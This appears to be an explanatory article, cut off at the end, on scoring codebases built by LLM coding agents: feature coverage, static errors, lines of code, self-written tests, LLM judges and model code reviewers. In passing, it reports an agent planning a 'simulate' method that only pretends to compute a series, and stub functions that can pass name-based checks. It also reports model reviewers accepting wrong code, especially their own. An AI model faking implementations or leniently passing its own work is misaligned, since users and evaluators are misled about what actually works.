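# Scoring Codebases Built by LLM Agents: Feature Coverage, Syntax Errors, Lines of Code and Self-Written Tests

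## What is being scored, and with what measures

A coding agent is a system built around a large language model that writes software with little or no human help. The model reads and writes files, runs tools such as a test runner, and reads their output, repeating these steps until it declares the task done. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents*, date the arrival of such systems to 2023 and distinguish them from earlier code generators mainly by autonomy and scope. An agent can plan, write, test and repair an entire project, whereas the older tools completed a line or filled in a function body.

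The agent starts from a specification, a written description of what the program must do. One specification that researchers have used to compare agents is for a URL shortener, a small web application that turns a long web address into a short one. It lists 17 required behaviours, called features, under six headings. For example, users can enter an address and get a short link that opens the original page. Users can also set an expiration date, account holders can edit or delete their links, and administrators can delete any link or account. The specification doesn't cover files, function names or the layout of the code, so the agent chooses these itself.

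Suppose the agent now hands over a program. Programmers would normally find out whether it works by running tests. A unit test is a short piece of code that calls one part of the program with a chosen input and compares the output with an expected result, meaning the output that counts as right. For the shortener, a test might pass in the address of a web page, take the short code that comes back, look that code up, and check that the lookup returns the address that went in. Here the expected result follows directly from the specification. (Testers call whatever supplies the expected result the test oracle.)

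Other features are harder to score. One item on the shortener's list is that administrators can monitor system performance and analytics. In one program that an agent built from this list, the "performance" data consist of the number of links and the number of clicks, and the specification is too vague to determine whether that is enough.

Who wrote the test also matters. A self-written test comes from the agent that wrote the program. The agent neither writes nor sees a hidden test, which someone else runs after the agent has finished. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), a study of agents that build whole repositories (all the files that make up a project), sorts existing benchmarks partly by whether their tests are hidden. Commit0 lets the agent run the tests that decide its score, so the agent never has to judge when the program is complete. NL2Repo and ProgramBench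 hide their tests from the agent.

### From one function to a whole codebase

Tests work well for grading a single function. The standard example is HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems that Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. For each problem, the model receives a signature, which fixes the function's name and inputs, and a short description of what the function should do. For example, `incr_list` should return a list with every element increased by 1, so that [1, 2, 3] becomes [2, 3, 4]. The model writes the body, which counts as correct if it passes the problem's unit tests (7.7 per problem on average). If the model makes *n* attempts at a problem and *c* of them pass, its score on that problem is *c*/*n*. The average score over all problems is called pass@1.

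Chen and colleagues had a good reason to prefer tests to the older practice of comparing the model's text with a reference answer. Many different programs do the same thing, and most of them would lose marks in a text comparison. Tests don't dictate how the function body is written, but they do constrain the signature, because a test that calls `incr_list` needs a function of that name that accepts a list.

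With a whole codebase, nobody has fixed the signature in advance. The difficulty shows in two URL shorteners printed in the appendices of *L2MAC* (Holt, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2023), the study that brought together the measures discussed here. The same system built both from the same list of features. In one, a free-standing function makes the short links and takes the expiration time as a number of minutes. In the other, the corresponding function sits inside a class (a bundle of data and functions) in a separate folder and takes an expiration date. To open an account, a browser sends a request to `/account` with the action "create" in the first program, and to `/account/create` in the second. Both designs are reasonable, but a test suite for either program would fail on the other, often before it had checked any features.

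Holt and colleagues make the same objection, arguing that hand-written tests "assume and impose a known interface". An interface is the set of names, inputs and outputs through which outside code uses a program. A fixed suite would therefore fail correct programs for being organised differently. They also complain that an expert has to write a new suite for every task.

Benchmark designers can get round this by publishing the interface along with the specification, as Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) do in *Zero2Repo*. Their tasks include an "Interface Contract" that fixes the names, arguments, return types and error types the hidden tests rely on, and leaves the architecture to the agent. Designers can also test the program from the outside. According to *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, each ProgramBench test runs the finished program and compares its output, its exit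 code (the number a program returns when it stops) and the files it writes with those of a reference implementation, an existing program whose behaviour counts as correct. Publishing the interface takes some design decisions away from the agent, while comparing behaviour in this way requires a program that already does the job.

For their main results, Holt and colleagues instead kept the specification loose and looked for measures that anyone could compute from whatever code the agents produced.

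### The L2MAC study

Holt and colleagues first released the paper on 2 October 2023 and presented it the following year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Its main subject is a method for getting long outputs from a model that can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, and the measures were a by-product. Holt and colleagues wrote that they knew of no existing benchmark for long code generation or automated tool for validating the results, so they had to supply both.

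The three main tasks come from real system design interview questions. The smallest is a URL shortener. The second is a microblogging service with posts of up to 280 characters, followers, likes, replies and private messages. The third is a chat application with 19 listed features, including read receipts, end-to-end encryption, group chats with administrators, and a queue that holds messages while a user is offline. No real database was available for any of the tasks. The instructions told the model to imitate one with an in-memory dictionary, so even a flawless program that followed them would lose all its user records when it restarted.

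Three methods competed, all of them running on GPT-4:

- GPT-4 alone received the same instructions and tools as the authors' own system, but had to deliver everything in one long response.
- AutoGPT, a popular open-source agent of the time, first boiled the specification down to a name, a role and five one-sentence goals. It then worked in a loop, summarising its earlier actions as it went.
- Code-L2MAC, the authors' system, turned the specification into a plan of at most ten steps and carried out each step with a cleared context. Whenever it wrote a file, a syntax checker and all the existing tests ran, and any errors went back to the model for repair.

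Code-L2MAC received continual feedback on syntax errors and on its own tests, while neither competitor had an equivalent check built into its loop. This difference matters for interpreting the scores because syntax errors and self-written tests are two of the study's four measures.

The L2MAC paper reports averages with 95% confidence intervals over ten runs of each method on each task. It excludes runs as failures if AutoGPT produced no code or fell into an endless loop, or if Code-L2MAC restarted a single step more than 30 times. The averages therefore describe only runs that ended with something to grade. Readers who want to know how often an agent delivers a usable program would want the failed runs counted as zeros.

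### The four scores

The first score is feature coverage, which the paper calls "Features %":

*feature coverage = 100 × (features judged to be implemented ÷ features in the specification)*

Feature coverage is the only one of the four scores that uses the specification. A feature counts as implemented if it is "fully and functionally implemented". GPT-4 is used in a separate call to count these features from the code, and nobody runs the program to check. Two hired software engineers also made the same count by hand for a sample of the programs. One of the URL shorteners had 15 of 17 features, or 88%.

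The second is the number of static errors, which are faults that a tool reports by reading the code without running it:

*errors = number of error messages from the code checker, over all files*

The checker is Pylint, a standard Python tool. The authors turned off its warnings and style complaints, leaving only the messages it classes as errors. Lower numbers are better.

The third is simply size:

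*lines of code = total number of lines in the generated files*

The results table marks every score except lines of code with an arrow showing whether higher or lower is better. The omission seems right, since a longer program may do more or may only be more verbose.

The fourth is the number of passing self-written tests:

*tests passed = number of the agent's own tests that pass when run*

This measure is the number of tests that pass, not the share. An agent that writes 14 tests and passes them all gets the same score as one that writes 40 and passes 14. An agent can also raise its score by writing more tests that pass, even if they check nothing new. Later experiments also include code coverage, the percentage of program lines that run during the tests. It is unrelated to feature coverage, since tests can run every line of a program that lacks half the features in its specification.

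### The results, and a discrepancy in them

The table below gives the averages over ten runs. It has two columns for passing tests because the paper prints two sets of figures, one in its main results table and one in a fuller version in the appendix.

| Application | Method | Feature coverage, % | Static errors | Lines of code | Own tests passed (main table) | Own tests passed (appendix) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
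| URL shortener | GPT-4 alone | 48.2 ± 15.2 | 0 | 107 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| | AutoGPT | 25.3 ± 19.6 | 0 | 136 | 3.3 | 0 |
| | Code-L2MAC | 91.6 ± 8.2 | 0 | 330 | 14 | 14 |
| Microblog | GPT-4 alone | 17.9 ± 8.3 | 3.75 | 106 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| | AutoGPT | 33.3 ± 18.0 | 0.6 | 148 | 3 | 0 |
| | Code-L2MAC | 82.4 ± 14.6 | 0 | 395 | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| Chat | GPT-4 alone | 11.0 ± 2.3 | 0.3 | 127 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| | AutoGPT | 23.1 ± 11.8 | 1.85 | 220 | 3.08 | 0.54 |
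| | Code-L2MAC | 59.4 ± 25.9 | 0 | 374 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

The two sets of figures agree for Code-L2MAC but not for GPT-4 alone or AutoGPT, apparently because of an error in the main table. Its "Tests Passed" figures for those two methods are identical to the appendix's figures for tests failed. The appendix is probably right, because Holt and colleagues also say in their discussion that AutoGPT wrote tests which then failed. If so, AutoGPT passed almost none of its own tests on any of the three tasks. The correction doesn't change the ranking, and Code-L2MAC is far ahead either way, but anyone who quotes the main table for the other two methods is probably reporting failed tests as passed.

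Code-L2MAC also has the highest feature coverage on every task. Its lead is clear on the first two tasks but less certain on the chat application, where the interval around its 59.4% extends down to about 33% and AutoGPT's extends up to about 35%. Error counts distinguish the methods much less. On the URL shortener, all three average zero errors, although their feature coverage ranges from a quarter to over nine tenths.

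These results come from 2023 models and are now useful only as a history of the measures. The version of GPT-4 in the study had a context window of 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which had to hold the instructions, the code and the error messages. Agents have since improved greatly. In *Zero2Repo*, Yang and colleagues gave current agents an empty workspace and asked them to build complete repositories in languages from Python to Zig. An agent got credit for a task only if its code passed every hidden test. GPT-6 Astra, working through OpenAI's coding tool Codex, solved 15 of the 17 tasks.

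In that benchmark, 121 submissions across all the agents went through the full set of hidden tests and failed, but 95 of them passed at least 90% of the tests. Counting the features in these nearly complete programs might well give the same result as for entirely correct ones. A rough measure that could rank the agents of 2023 may therefore be much less useful for ranking those of 2026.

### Existing, reachable, correct

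A feature works if its code exists, a user can reach that code, and the code behaves correctly. A feature can have some of these properties without the others. A user can reach the code if something they can do, such as clicking a button, opening a page or sending a request, causes it to run. The code behaves correctly if it gives the result the specification calls for. None of the four scores requires anyone to start the finished application and use it.

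The expiration feature of the URL shortener shows all three, because Holt and colleagues print several programs written from the same list. In AutoGPT's version, the function `set_expiration_date` is a stub, meaning it has a name and a list of inputs but no working code. A search for the feature by name would find it, even though the feature is not implemented. Stubs can also disable the finished code around them. The same program has a stub where it should check that an address is valid. An empty function returns nothing, which Python treats as "no", so the program would reject every address.

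One of the two Code-L2MAC programs contains real code for link expiration. Its link-making function accepts a lifetime in minutes and stores it, and the link stops resolving when the time is up. But the code that handles user requests never passes a lifetime to this function, so users cannot set one and every link expires after the default 15 minutes. The GPT-4 judge still credited the feature. The agent's own test of expiration calls the function directly, so it would not detect the missing connection.

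The other Code-L2MAC program fails at the last stage, because it checks the expiration date when a visitor opens a short link but handles expired links incorrectly. If the date has passed, the lookup function returns an error message as ordinary text. The calling code checks only whether the function returned something, so it counts a click and redirects the visitor to the error message as if the message were a web address.

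Today's agents still write code that has some of these properties but lacks others. In *GameSWE* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents' code inside running video games, the most common kind of failure was code that the agent wrote but did not fully connect to the game. In 389 unsuccessful attempts, the code loaded and ran but failed at least one test of the requested behaviour. In another case, three new Jokers never appeared in the game because the agent's code relied on a wrong assumption about how the game's mod loader defines a Joker. *GameSWE* notes that tests which call the new functions directly, without loading them into the game, would miss such errors.

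*VISTA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests 14 agent systems on building web and mobile applications from page designs. Every button, field and link gets a placement score for whether it appears where the design put it, and a behaviour score for whether it responds properly when a testing program operates it. On the web applications, 13 of the 14 systems scored lower on behaviour than on placement, with averages of 0.54 and 0.64. The combined score multiplies the two scores for each control and averages the results, so a button that is in the right place but does nothing earns zero. The best system's combined score on the web tasks was 0.553. In a separate audit of 12 of the systems, 90.1% of the web applications they delivered had at least one control that did not respond at all.

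## How the share of implemented features is counted

The L2MAC study measures feature coverage with a model judge, a language model that decides whether code meets a requirement. The judge reads the program and reports how many features it contains without operating it, whereas Guo and colleagues found dead buttons by operating them. Holt and colleagues describe the procedure in an appendix and print one full example, with the prompt and GPT-4's reply, so a reader can trace a score from the specification to the percentage.

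### From specification to percentage

The procedure has four steps:

1. The specification supplies a numbered checklist. The task descriptions already have this form, with an empty box before each item, so the agent and the judge work from the same list.
2. A script gathers every file the agent produced, puts each file's name above its contents, and pastes everything into one prompt below the checklist. The agent's own test files go in as well.
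3. GPT-4 reads the prompt and replies with a count of the implemented features. The last line of the reply has a fixed format, such as `FEATURES_FUNCTIONAL=15`.
4. A second script finds the number in that line with a text search. Dividing it by the number of items on the checklist gives the percentage.

The prompt contains no test results, so the judge sees the tests only as more code to read.

The second script keeps only the final number in GPT-4's reply, so if GPT-4 ticked 14 boxes and then wrote 15, the program would score 15. Holt and colleagues note that the checklist helps the model keep count, and in their printed example the ticks add up to the reported number.

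The wording of the prompt matters more, because it gave the judge a looser instruction than the definition of feature coverage suggests. The definition requires full and functional implementation, but the prompt first asks how many features "are implemented in the provided code" and mentions full implementation only in the label above the code. In the printed example, the checklist also includes an instruction to add one for each feature "present in the code". A feature can be present without being complete, as the URL shorteners showed.

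### Checking the 15 ticks

The table compares GPT-4's judgments with the printed code for one example, the Code-L2MAC URL shortener in which every link expires after 15 minutes. GPT-4 marked 15 of the 17 features as implemented, or 88.2%.

| Feature | GPT-4's tick | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Enter a URL to shorten | Yes | Accepts one at `/shorten` |
| 1.2 Check that the URL is active and legitimate | Yes | Requests the page and expects a success code |
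| 1.3 Generate a unique short URL | Yes | Computes ten characters from the long address |
| 1.4 Choose a custom short link | No | Nothing |
| 2.1 Short URL redirects to the original | Yes | Redirects until the link expires |
| 3.1 View statistics | Yes | Returns a list of clicks for a given link |
| 3.2 View number of clicks | Yes | Gives no total, but the user can count the list |
| 3.3 View date and time of each click | Yes | Includes them in the list |
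| 3.4 View location of each click | No | Stores only the visitor's network address |
| 4.1 Create an account | Yes | Takes a username and password |
| 4.2 View all one's own links | Yes | Lists them |
| 4.3 Edit or delete one's own links | Yes | Has no edit function, and no web request reaches the account's delete function |
| 4.4 View analytics for all one's own links | Yes | Shows them one link at a time |
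| 5.1 Administrators view all links | Yes | Lists them at `/admin` |
| 5.2 Administrators delete any link or account | Yes | Accepts both requests at `/admin` |
| 5.3 Administrators monitor performance and analytics | Yes | Gives two totals |
| 6.1 Set an expiration date | Yes | Offers users no way to set one |

Two of the ticks are wrong on any ordinary reading. Item 6.1 is ticked although users have no way to set the expiration date, and item 4.3 is ticked although the program has nothing for editing a link. The program does have a function that removes a link from a user's account, and one of the agent's tests calls it directly, but no web address leads to it. Without these two ticks the score is 13 of 17, or 76.5%. The other printed Code-L2MAC program has a web address for editing links, so the system could produce this feature.

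Four more ticks depend on how strictly one reads the list. Item 3.2 counts if a list of clicks is acceptable in place of a number, and item 4.4 counts if looking up links one by one is acceptable. The "performance" data behind item 5.3 are limited, and the link total omits links that nobody has clicked yet. Item 1.3 requires a unique short URL, but the program computes the short code from the long address alone. Two people who shorten the same page therefore get the same link and share its click record, and if either submits the address again, the link's 15-minute clock restarts. A strict reader who rejected all four would count 9 of 17, or 53%.

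GPT-4 left item 3.4 blank even though the program records the visitor's network address, from which another program could estimate a location, so it wasn't simply ticking everything. Its reply gives no reasons, so a reader can't tell whether it overlooked the missing connections behind items 4.3 and 6.1 or read "present in the code" literally. Both mistakes would have been easier to spot if GPT-4 had been required to name the function and web address behind each tick.

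Each item on this checklist is worth 5.9 percentage points, so the two wrong ticks add nearly 12 points to this program's score. The confidence interval reported for Code-L2MAC on this task doesn't account for such errors, because it reflects only the variation between runs. A judge that wrongly ticked the same number of items in every run would raise the average without widening the interval. One example can't show how often this happens. The next section covers the comparison with human reviewers.

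### How the checklist changes the score

Even if every item is judged correctly, the score depends on how someone divided the specification into items. Among the URL shortener's six headings, analytics has four items, while redirection and expiration have one each. A program that did everything except redirect visitors would be useless as a URL shortener but could still score 16 of 17, or 94%. A program that lacked only the four analytics items would still redirect visitors but would score 13 of 17, or 76%.

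The items also overlap. Anyone who can see the number of clicks on a link (3.2) can already see some statistics about it (3.1), so one piece of work can count as two items. Dependencies between features can also inflate the count. In the printed program, the code that records a click runs only when a visitor follows a short link. If redirection broke before that code ran, the click statistics would stay empty, but a judge reading the analytics code could still tick every analytics item.

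The next table shows the same URL shortener's score under four rules. Holt and colleagues use the first, and the others are defensible alternatives.

| Scoring rule | With GPT-4's 15 ticks | Without the two wrong ticks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 17 items | 88.2% | 76.5% |
| Average of the shares under the six headings | 91.7% | 70.8% |
| Share of headings with every item ticked | 66.7% | 33.3% |
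| Share of headings with at least one item ticked | 100% | 83.3% |

The scores range from 33% to 100%, although the code is identical in every cell. The two wrong ticks add 12 points under the first rule and 21 under the second. They add more under the second because expiration is the only item under its heading, so the heading scores zero without that tick.

Splitting the specification into separate items matters most when one item bundles several behaviours. In the microblog specification, "like, retweet, and reply to posts" is a single item. A program with likes and replies but no retweets should get no credit for it, because the feature isn't fully implemented. If the three behaviours were separate items, the program would get credit for two of them. Editing a profile is also one item, covering a picture, a biography, a website link and a location.

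With equal weights, an agent can make up for skipping an important feature by adding a minor one. On the chat application's list, each item is worth 5.3 points, so support for emojis, GIFs and stickers counts as much as end-to-end encryption. A team could fix this by weighting the items before seeing any programs, or by marking some as essential and reporting them separately. Both methods require a judgment about importance, but equal weighting is also such a judgment, and probably one that few users of a chat application would share.

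Comparing percentages from different checklists therefore tells us little. Code-L2MAC scored lower on the chat application than on the microblog, possibly because the task was harder, the checklist was more finely divided, or both. Comparing different agents on the same checklist is safer, although unequal weights could still reverse a close ranking.

### Requirements that are not on the list

Features missing from the checklist don't affect the score. The URL shortener's checklist has items for accounts and for administrators, but none for logging in or for checking who is making a request. The printed program takes a password when someone opens an account, but anyone with the username can then view that account's links or delete the account without the password.

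The administrators' page is open to everyone. One of the agent's tests requests `/admin` without logging in, receives the list of all links and users, and passes. Any visitor could delete another person's links through this page. The program still earns the ticks for items 5.1 and 5.2, because administrators can do what those items describe.

Most programmers would take "administrator" to imply access control. GPT-4 might have done so too and left the items unticked, but nothing in the prompt told it to. The count also depends heavily on what the list's author included. The microblog specification lists secure authentication as a feature, so a microblog would lose a feature from its count for a flaw that doesn't affect a URL shortener's count.

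Adding every implicit requirement would make the lists very long, and some requirements are hard to mark as simply met or unmet. For an event-planning application, Holt and colleagues did include "Ensuring user data protection and privacy" alongside items such as a calendar view, but it is hard to say what code would fully meet that requirement.

### Partial credit and whole programs

Holt and colleagues argue that a program should be judged by how many of the expected features it delivers. To the objection that a program either works or doesn't, they reply that "Is it fully functional?" is too sparse a measure because it doesn't capture degrees of correctness. Proving that a codebase has no bugs is very hard, and most codebases in use have some. People don't call those programs non-functional, yet they would agree that each correct repair makes a program more functional.

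This is a good argument for partial credit, especially when scoring agents from 2023. On the chat application, an all-or-nothing score would probably have been zero for both GPT-4 alone and AutoGPT, hiding the difference between them. Partial credit also suits a programmer who plans to finish the job by hand and wants to know how much work is left.

The argument is for counting the share of features that work. The study measures GPT-4's estimate of that share from reading the code, which Holt and colleagues themselves call a proxy. The URL shortener would still need both corrections even if everyone agreed with giving partial credit.

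Partial credit also hides how rarely everything works at once. Suppose that each of 17 features works with probability 0.95, independently of the others. Average feature coverage is then 95%, but the chance that a given program has all 17 is

*0.95¹⁷ ≈ 0.42*

So more than half of the programs would lack at least one feature. For a 90% chance of a complete program, each feature would have to work with a probability of about 0.994. At Code-L2MAC's average of 91.6% on the URL shortener, the same formula gives about a 22% chance of a complete program.

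Features share code, so their failures aren't independent. If one fault tends to break many features together, the failures cluster in a few programs and more of the others are complete. At the extreme, 5% of programs would lack every feature and the other 95% would be complete. If instead no program lacked more than one of the 17 features, 17 × 5% = 85% of programs would lack exactly one and 15% would be complete. An average coverage of 95% is compatible with any share of complete programs from 15% to 95%, so that share has to be counted separately.

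Alongside the average, a study could report how many of its ten programs had every feature. This takes no extra work, since the judge already returns a number for each run. The count is more useful than the average to someone who wants to use the program as delivered, especially if it covers only the essential features. It is also more sensitive to judging errors, because one feature wrongly marked as implemented can make an incomplete program count as complete.

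### Categories and votes in RepoCraft

Later studies have changed both the list and how a model checks it. For the RepoCraft benchmark in *RPG*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked agents to build counterparts of six well-known Python projects, including the machine learning library scikit-learn and the web framework Django. They gave the agents a short description under a made-up name to make the original harder to recall. GPT-4 read the URL shortener in one prompt, but RepoCraft's human-written originals average about 950,000 tokens of code, far too much for its judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, to read that way.

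For the list, Luo and colleagues took functional categories from each project's official documentation. The web request library, requests, has 22 and the statistics library statsmodels has 88. Their definition of coverage is

*coverage = 100 × (categories with at least one matching function ÷ all categories)*

This rule is close to the most lenient one in the URL shortener table, which gave 100% and 83.3%. One matching function is enough for a category to count as covered, however many the original has in that category. The rule suits a short, open-ended description, where nobody told the agent which functions to include. But it measures breadth, so a program with only one function from each category would score 100%.

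Writing more functions helps under this rule, because each one is another chance to match a category and surplus functions are not penalized. A separate novelty score counts functions that fit no category. ZeroRepo, the agent system that Luo and colleagues propose, plans a program in detail before writing it. For the scikit-learn counterpart, the plan grew from about 336 functions after five rounds of planning to about 1,258 after 30. Coverage rose from 70.2% to 95.7%, a gain of 12 of the 47 categories from more than 900 additional functions.

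Those percentages describe the plan, and the captions to the main results also refer to the number of planned functionalities, so at least part of the coverage score may reflect what an agent planned to build. That would make it a weaker claim than the L2MAC study's, where the judge was at least given the finished code.

In one of the printed work logs, the agent's task was to write a class for a symbolic mathematics library, with methods for expanding an expression into a series, differentiating special functions and simplifying inequalities. Before coding, the agent wrote that it would "simulate" the series expansion. The method would check its inputs and then return the original expression labelled "asymptotic_series", without computing any series. The agent planned to do much the same for the other two methods. A function like this is harder to catch than a stub because it has a sensible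 name, a description, error handling and a return value. It would count towards coverage if features were matched by name or description.

The second measure, voting rate, is aimed at this problem. Luo and colleagues derived 1,052 tasks from the original projects' own tests. Each task describes one algorithm in words. A model first searches the generated program for the function or class most likely to implement it, a step called localisation. It then checks whether that code does what the description requires, with majority votes over two rounds. The voting rate is the share of tasks that pass:

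*voting rate = 100 × (tasks confirmed by majority vote ÷ all tasks)*

Unlike in the L2MAC procedure, the model judges one item at a time and looks at a specific piece of code. Repeated votes reduce the effect of an occasional error, but they can't remove one that the model makes every time. The model votes after reading the code, while a final step runs a test adapted from the original project, and the results are lower. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a voting rate of 52.5% with the Claude 4 Sonnet model and passed 33.9% of the adapted tests.

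Claude Code's coverage was 54.2%, almost the same as its voting rate. Paper2Code, which follows a fixed sequence of planning and coding steps, covered 30.2% of the categories when it ran on Qwen3-Coder, but only 15.9% of the tasks passed the vote. The two percentages have different denominators, so the exact difference between them means little, but the gap is consistent with a program that implements a little in many categories and not much in any of them.

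Luo and colleagues also ran the procedure on the human-written originals. These must contain the algorithms, because the tasks come from their own tests, yet the voting rate was 92.0%. In the other 8% of cases, the model failed either to find the right code or to recognise it. A realistic ceiling for ZeroRepo's best voting rate of 75.0% is therefore 92.0% rather than 100%. Running a judge on programs that have every feature shows how often it misses one, but not how often it credits a feature that is absent. Both errors in the URL shortener were of this second kind. Finding them requires programs with known gaps, such as a copy of a working project with a few features removed.

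### A human score from 0 to 4

*RealBench* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) includes tests and human ratings in its evaluation instead of a checklist. The benchmark consists of 61 Python repositories that appeared on GitHub after December 2024. A model receives a written description of the repository's purpose and diagrams that name the packages, classes and methods it should contain. People rate the result on a scale from 0 to 4, and this score is called Requirement@k.

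This procedure reverses the L2MAC one by starting from the generated code. DeepWiki, an agent that analyses repositories, reads the code and describes what the program appears to do. A person with three years of programming experience checks this description against the code and corrects it. A second person then compares it with the true requirements and gives the score. In Requirement@*k*, *k* is the number of attempts. Each model produced only one solution per task, so all the results are for Requirement@1.

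Someone who works backwards from the code, describing the program before consulting the feature list, is more likely to notice that it does a different job from the one requested. A judge who starts with the list looks for each feature and may accept something that resembles it. Li and colleagues give the example of a tool that was supposed to audit the text and metadata stored in a type of database. The generated program could create, delete and clean up collections of data, but it did no auditing. A checklist with several items about handling collections might have given it a respectable percentage.

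The score can also cover qualities that feature lists tend to omit. Li and colleagues introduced it partly because tests of behaviour miss qualities such as performance and security. One task was to build a tool that checks database changes and stops unsafe ones. The generated version passed text to the operating system in a way that would let an attacker run their own commands, and it didn't work on Windows. The URL shortener's open administrators' page is the same sort of fault.

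The score leaves out detail. A 2 could mean that half the functions are missing, or that all of them are there but the main one is wrong. The score also still depends on how features are weighted, which is now decided by the scoring instructions and the judgment of the person who applies them. Since the scale isn't a count, a 2 out of 4 doesn't mean that 50% of the features are implemented, and it shouldn't be compared with a feature coverage score as if it did.

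The published results also give some reason for caution. Li and colleagues report 2.29 as the best average, but their scores by repository size don't average more than about 2.1 for any model and method. The scores for the 14 smallest repositories are stranger. When GPT-4o wrote each one in one go, 97% of the planned components were present, 24% of the tests passed and the requirement score was 2.63. When it wrote them file by file, all the components were present, 20% of the tests passed and the requirement score fell to 0.92. The human scorers may have seen a real difference that the tests missed, but with 14 programs and one person's score for each, the difference may also be noise.

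## How accurate a model's feature count is

Holt and colleagues hired two software engineers, who had no part in writing the paper, to check GPT-4's feature counts. The engineers reviewed programs from three runs of each method on each task and counted only features they had verified as correct and complete. Holt and colleagues treat the engineers' count as the truth. Because GPT-4's count has a reported correlation of 0.976 with it, they conclude that GPT-4 is a good and much cheaper substitute for the engineers.

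| Application | Method | Engineers, % | GPT-4 as judge, % | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL shortener | GPT-4 alone | 31.4 | 53.6 | +22.2 |
| | AutoGPT | 15.7 | 25.3 | +9.6 |
| | Code-L2MAC | 78.4 | 91.6 | +13.2 |
| Microblog | GPT-4 alone | 11.1 | 19.5 | +8.4 |
| | AutoGPT | 6.35 | 33.3 | +27.0 |
| | Code-L2MAC | 61.9 | 82.4 | +20.5 |
| Chat | GPT-4 alone | 10 | 11 | +1.0 |
| | AutoGPT | 15 | 23.1 | +8.1 |
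| | Code-L2MAC | 60 | 59.4 | −0.6 |

GPT-4's figure is higher in eight of the nine rows, and the average difference across all nine is about 12 points. Both counts put Code-L2MAC far ahead on every task, so the study's main result holds with either one.

The order of the other two methods, AutoGPT and GPT-4 alone, depends on whether GPT-4 or the engineers counted the features. On the microblog, GPT-4 credited AutoGPT with 33.3% of the features, nearly 14 points more than GPT-4 alone. The engineers credited AutoGPT with only 6.35% and ranked it below GPT-4 alone. Their percentages fit totals of 4 features for AutoGPT and 7 for GPT-4 alone, out of 63 (three programs with 21 features each). A difference of three features is weak evidence that GPT-4 alone was better, but it doesn't support AutoGPT's lead in GPT-4's count.

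### Correlation is not agreement

The usual correlation coefficient, Pearson's *r*, measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. If *h* is the engineers' percentage for a program, *g* is GPT-4's, and a bar marks an average, then

*r = Σ(h − h̄)(g − ḡ) ÷ √[Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(g − ḡ)²]*

Subtracting the averages removes any constant error. A judge that added 12 points to every program's true score would have a correlation of 1, as would a judge that halved every true score.

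A few very high scores can also produce most of a correlation. For the nine pairs in the table, *r* is 0.945, but it drops to 0.76 without Code-L2MAC's three pairs. Holt and colleagues report 0.976, which they may have calculated from individual programs.

Some of the 12-point difference may come from comparing different programs. GPT-4's column exactly matches the averages in the main table, which Holt and colleagues describe as averages over ten runs. (Elsewhere, they give 48.2% and 17.9% for GPT-4 alone on the first two tasks.) Three URL shorteners with 17 features each give 51 judgments, and the engineers' 78.4% is 40 out of 51. No whole number out of 51 gives GPT-4's 91.6%, so the two columns can't both be averages over the same three programs.

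Even so, GPT-4 probably did count too many features. It wrongly ticked two features in the printed URL shortener, which added 11.8 points to the score. That is close to the 13.2-point difference between GPT-4's and the engineers' scores for Code-L2MAC on that task. An error of this size matters more when few features are missing. The engineers found 21.6% of the features missing from Code-L2MAC's URL shorteners, while GPT-4 found 8.4% missing. If the programs were comparable, GPT-4 credited about six in ten of the features that the engineers found missing.

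Comparing totals can also hide errors that cancel out. If a judge ticks five features and an engineer ticks five different ones, their totals match although they disagree on all ten. A stricter check compares verdicts one at a time on code already known to be right or wrong.

### Ten models review matched pairs

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, ran a large check of this kind with current models. They had already tested ten models on series of change requests for real Python projects, using hidden tests to decide whether each change was correct. For each model, they chose 109 wrong implementations and paired each with a correct one from another attempt by the same model at the same request. Each model then reviewed all 2,180 implementations, for 21,800 reviews in total.

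The reviewer worked in a fresh copy of the project, with no information about which model had written the code. It could write and run its own tests, and could make up to 60 model calls before it had to accept the code, reject it or abstain.

On average, the reviewers accepted 76.8% of the wrong implementations and rejected 17.6% of the correct ones. Half of the implementations were correct, so the average error rate was (76.8 + 17.6) ÷ 2 = 47.2%. The reviewers were therefore right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

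This average combines two very different ways of failing. Seven lenient reviewers (four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3) accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code. The three GPT models were strict, and rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct code. Youden's *J* puts both kinds of error into one number:

*J = share of wrong code rejected + share of correct code accepted − 1*

A perfect reviewer has a *J* of 1. A reviewer that accepts everything scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. The table shows two lenient reviewers and two strict ones.

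| Reviewer | Wrong code rejected, % | Correct code accepted, % | *J* | Both verdicts in a pair right, % | Both verdicts in a pair wrong, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 23.0 | 92.2 | 0.15 | 18.8 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 7.6 | 96.5 | 0.04 | 6.7 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 | 45.1 | 58.5 | 0.04 | 12.9 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.6 | 41.6 | 0.01 | 8.6 | 7 |

For Claude Opus 5.5, *J* is 0.230 + 0.922 − 1 = 0.152, the highest of the ten. The last column can be calculated from the others, because *J* also equals the share of pairs in which both verdicts are right minus the share in which both are wrong.

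GPT-6 Astra rejected wrong code most often, but not because it could find the mistakes. In 8.6% of pairs it rejected the wrong version and accepted the correct one, and in about 7% it did the opposite. It gave both versions the same verdict in the remaining 84%, so its verdicts seem to have depended more on the request than on the code.

Running tests didn't solve the problem. The reviewer wrote tests that ran and exercised the code in 94–98% of reviews, and counting only those reviews changes each rate by at most two percentage points.

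Some reviewers were also more likely to accept wrong code if they had written it themselves. The three GPT models accepted 68–82% of their own wrong implementations but only 37–52% of those by other models, although they weren't told who wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'. In the L2MAC study, GPT-4 both wrote and judged the code for all three methods. Similar leniency could have raised every score without favouring any one method.

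### What *J* does to a coverage score

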